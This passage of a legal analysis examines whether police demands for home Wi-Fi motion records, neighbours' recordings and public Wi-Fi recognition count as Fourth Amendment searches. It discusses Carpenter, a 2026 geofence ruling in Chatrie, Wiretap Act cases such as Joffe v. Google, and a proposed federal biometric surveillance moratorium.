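Police can demand records from Comcast without pointing any device at a home. For decades, the third-party doctrine made such demands easy. Under it, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court refused to extend the doctrine to a week of location records from a mobile phone company. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers and that people do not meaningfully choose to share them, because a phone is indispensable in modern life.

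The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied data on 19 users without naming them. Police narrowed the list to nine and received two hours of movements for each, inside and outside the area. They then asked for three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

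On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. Five justices joined the majority opinion, Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons, and three dissented. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the main difference from *Carpenter* was that the records covered a few hours rather than days or months. The majority saw no reason to give police unrestricted access to even a short period of records, partly because police could choose exactly which hours they wanted from a complete history.

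The decision did not ban geofence warrants. The court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant in this case was specific enough and had probable cause at each step. The appeals court can also reconsider whether the police's good-faith reliance on the warrant lets prosecutors use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid. Two justices would have held the last two steps unlawful because the warrant let officers choose whom to investigate further.

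Several parts of the ruling would help a WiFi Motion customer:

- Motion records come from inside a home, where protection is strongest. The U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier case in which even a simple radio beeper counted as a search because it could show whether an object or person was in a house.
- The government conceded in *Chatrie* that following someone's phone into a private home would "probably" be a search, even for two hours.
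- Google's users consult their location history as a kind of personal journal. Comcast's customers can look back through a week of events in much the same way.

The government's best reply is that WiFi Motion, unlike a phone, is optional, because customers have to turn it on and accept its disclosure terms. Google's location feature was optional too, but the majority stressed that Google repeatedly urged people to enable it and warned some that their devices would not work correctly without it. The majority also reasoned that using apps is part of ordinary phone use. A court could decide that a home motion detector is more like a utility account, whose records police used in both *Kyllo* and *Denson*.

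But motion records can show when someone went to bed, whereas a utility bill shows only how much electricity a household used in a month. After *Chatrie*, a police demand for motion records would probably be a search, although this extends a ruling about phones to a different product. Police could still act without a warrant in an emergency. It is less clear what would happen if Comcast volunteered the records, as its terms appear to allow, because *Chatrie* concerned data that the police had demanded.

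Partners and guests never accepted Comcast's terms, so it is harder to argue that they voluntarily shared anything. But they would have to show that the search violated their own rights, which may be difficult for someone who visited for only an hour. Gorsuch would drop the privacy test and ask whether the records are a person's own "papers" or "effects", which would probably favour the account holder over a guest.

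Police could also request motion records in the way they requested location records from Google. After a burglary, they might ask Comcast which homes within 150 metres registered movement between two and three in the morning. The request would expose the habits of many innocent households, and removing customers' names would hide very little because each account has an address. The Supreme Court left open in *Chatrie* the questions that determine whether a warrant could authorise such a request.

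### Recordings from a neighbour

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private individuals. If a neighbour records a home's BFI on their own initiative, works out when the residents are in and gives the results to the police, accepting them is generally not a search. The neighbour may have broken another law, but that alone would not make the evidence unconstitutional.

*Kyllo* applies if the police asked a neighbour to record the Wi-Fi signals, because the neighbour is then acting for the government. Otherwise, officers could avoid the ruling by asking a civilian to hold the receiver.

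The problem is harder if the neighbour hands over raw data, such as a file of beamforming angles, without knowing what it reveals. If police then ran a recognition model on the file, they would learn much more than the neighbour had. Under earlier decisions on parcels opened by private parties, police may generally repeat what the private party did but need a warrant to go significantly further. A court could apply the same limit to the file. Police might answer that they only drew inferences from data they lawfully held, which is again the argument about measurement and inference in *Kyllo*.

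| How police learn that a suspect was home | Is it probably a search? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the home from the street | Yes, under *Kyllo* | Whether Wi-Fi sensing counts as being in general public use |
| Demanding the provider's motion records | Yes, by analogy with *Chatrie* | Whether an optional home feature is like a phone |
| Accepting a neighbour's results | No, if the neighbour acted independently | Whether police may analyse raw recordings further |

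### People in public places

*Kyllo* protects homes, so it gives little protection to someone in a café. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements, since anyone can see them. Police in that case had used a beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. By the same reasoning, police who used a receiver to recognise customers in one café would probably not be carrying out a search, because an officer at the next table could see them too.

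The court has since become more concerned about technology that makes tracking cheap. In 2012, five justices considered long-term GPS tracking of a car to be a search, even on public roads. In *Carpenter*, the court objected that phone records cover everyone, not only suspects, and let police trace past movements. In *Chatrie*, it worried that officers could find out who attended a clinic or a political rally.

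A city-wide network of Wi-Fi sensors that stored everyone's movements would raise all these concerns. Current technology could hardly support one, because BFId's models transferred badly between positions and months. A single receiver outside a clinic is more realistic, at least for recognising people within one visit. But it is harder to challenge, because it records only one public place and cannot track people home as a phone can. Police would probably compare it to an ordinary security camera, and *Carpenter* did not restrict those.

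### Whether recording feedback counts as wiretapping

The federal Wiretap Act might protect people in public places, since it does not depend on where a communication takes place. It prohibits both police and private individuals from intercepting electronic communications, with exceptions. Victims can sue, and a court may award $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater. The prohibition would apply only if recording unencrypted BFI counts as intercepting a communication.

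The closest case is *Joffe v. Google* (2013). Between 2007 and 2010, Google's Street View cars recorded data from nearby Wi-Fi networks while photographing streets. They collected basic information, such as network names and signal strengths, and fragments of emails, passwords and documents from unencrypted networks. In total, they collected about 600 gigabytes of data from more than 30 countries.

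Google argued that the Wiretap Act allows anyone to intercept a "radio communication" that is not encrypted. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in its amended opinion, which Google (2014) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court. It held that the term means a mainly auditory broadcast, such as AM radio or a walkie-talkie transmission, and does not cover data sent over Wi-Fi. Recording Wi-Fi data is therefore not automatically legal just because the data is unencrypted.

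The act has a more general exception for communications that are "readily accessible to the general public". The court first ruled that Wi-Fi data did not meet this description either, because the signals do not travel far and most people lack the expertise to decode them, according to *Ben Joffe v. Google* by EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief against Google's position. The court removed that part of its ruling in December 2013. Google cited a federal court in Illinois that had reached the opposite conclusion because Wi-Fi traffic is easy to record. The point is unsettled, and free tools for decoding BFI strengthen the observer's argument that the exception applies.

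Unlike the messages in *Joffe*, a beamforming report contains no words, pictures or files. This matters because interception under the act means acquiring the "contents" of a communication. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation*, a case about Facebook and the games company Zynga, Ikuta (2014) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the plaintiffs had not shown that any contents were disclosed. The disputed data were a user's Facebook ID and the address of the page they were viewing. *The uphill climb continues for privacy class act* (2014), by the law firm Dorsey, explains that the court distinguished such records from the "intended message conveyed by the communication".

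On the narrower reading, recording BFI is not interception, because nobody intends to convey a message with it. A laptop sends the report automatically, and its owner probably does not know it exists. The report is more like the signal strengths Google collected than an email. The information it reveals about a passer-by is even further from an intended message, since neither device sent the report to convey that information.

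The broader reading relies on the act's definition of an electronic communication, which includes the transfer of "data" or "intelligence of any nature" by radio. A beamforming report transfers data from one device to another. The details in *Zynga* accompanied a request for a web page, but a beamforming report is sent to convey the angles themselves. The angles could therefore be the report's contents, and the devices' hardware addresses the accompanying record.

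The narrower reading fits *Zynga* better, because the court tied contents to what someone meant to communicate. No court appears to have applied either reading to beamforming reports. An observer who measures CSI directly has an even stronger defence, since the measurement does not require reading any data the devices send to each other.

Even the broader reading would do little for passers-by. The act gives the right to sue to people whose communications someone intercepts, which here would mean the laptop's owner rather than the person whose walk affected the report. The act might stop the man at the corner table from intercepting the reports, but it generally allows a party to a communication to record it, so the café could keep those its own router received.

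### A proposed moratorium and the record of police use

Congress could directly restrict police use of recognition systems. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reported on 28 September that lawmakers had reintroduced a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems. A moratorium limited to federal systems would not by itself stop a city police force from using Wi-Fi recognition.

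Whether the moratorium would cover Wi-Fi depends on how it defines biometric surveillance. Earlier moratorium bills, introduced from 2020 onwards, covered faces, gait, voice and other "immutable" characteristics detected from a distance. Such wording does not require a camera, so it would cover a radio system that recognised people by their gait. It would fit less well if the system relied on clothes or posture, and it would probably not cover a motion detector that did not recognise people.

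None of the earlier bills became law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the revived moratorium has little chance unless lawmakers introduce it again.

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of police using Wi-Fi to identify a person, in the United States or elsewhere. The technology works poorly when the day or room changes, so police have little reason to prefer it to cameras or phone records. But the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that police have never tried it, because the public may not learn of a covert method unless it comes up in a prosecution, as the radar did in Denson's.
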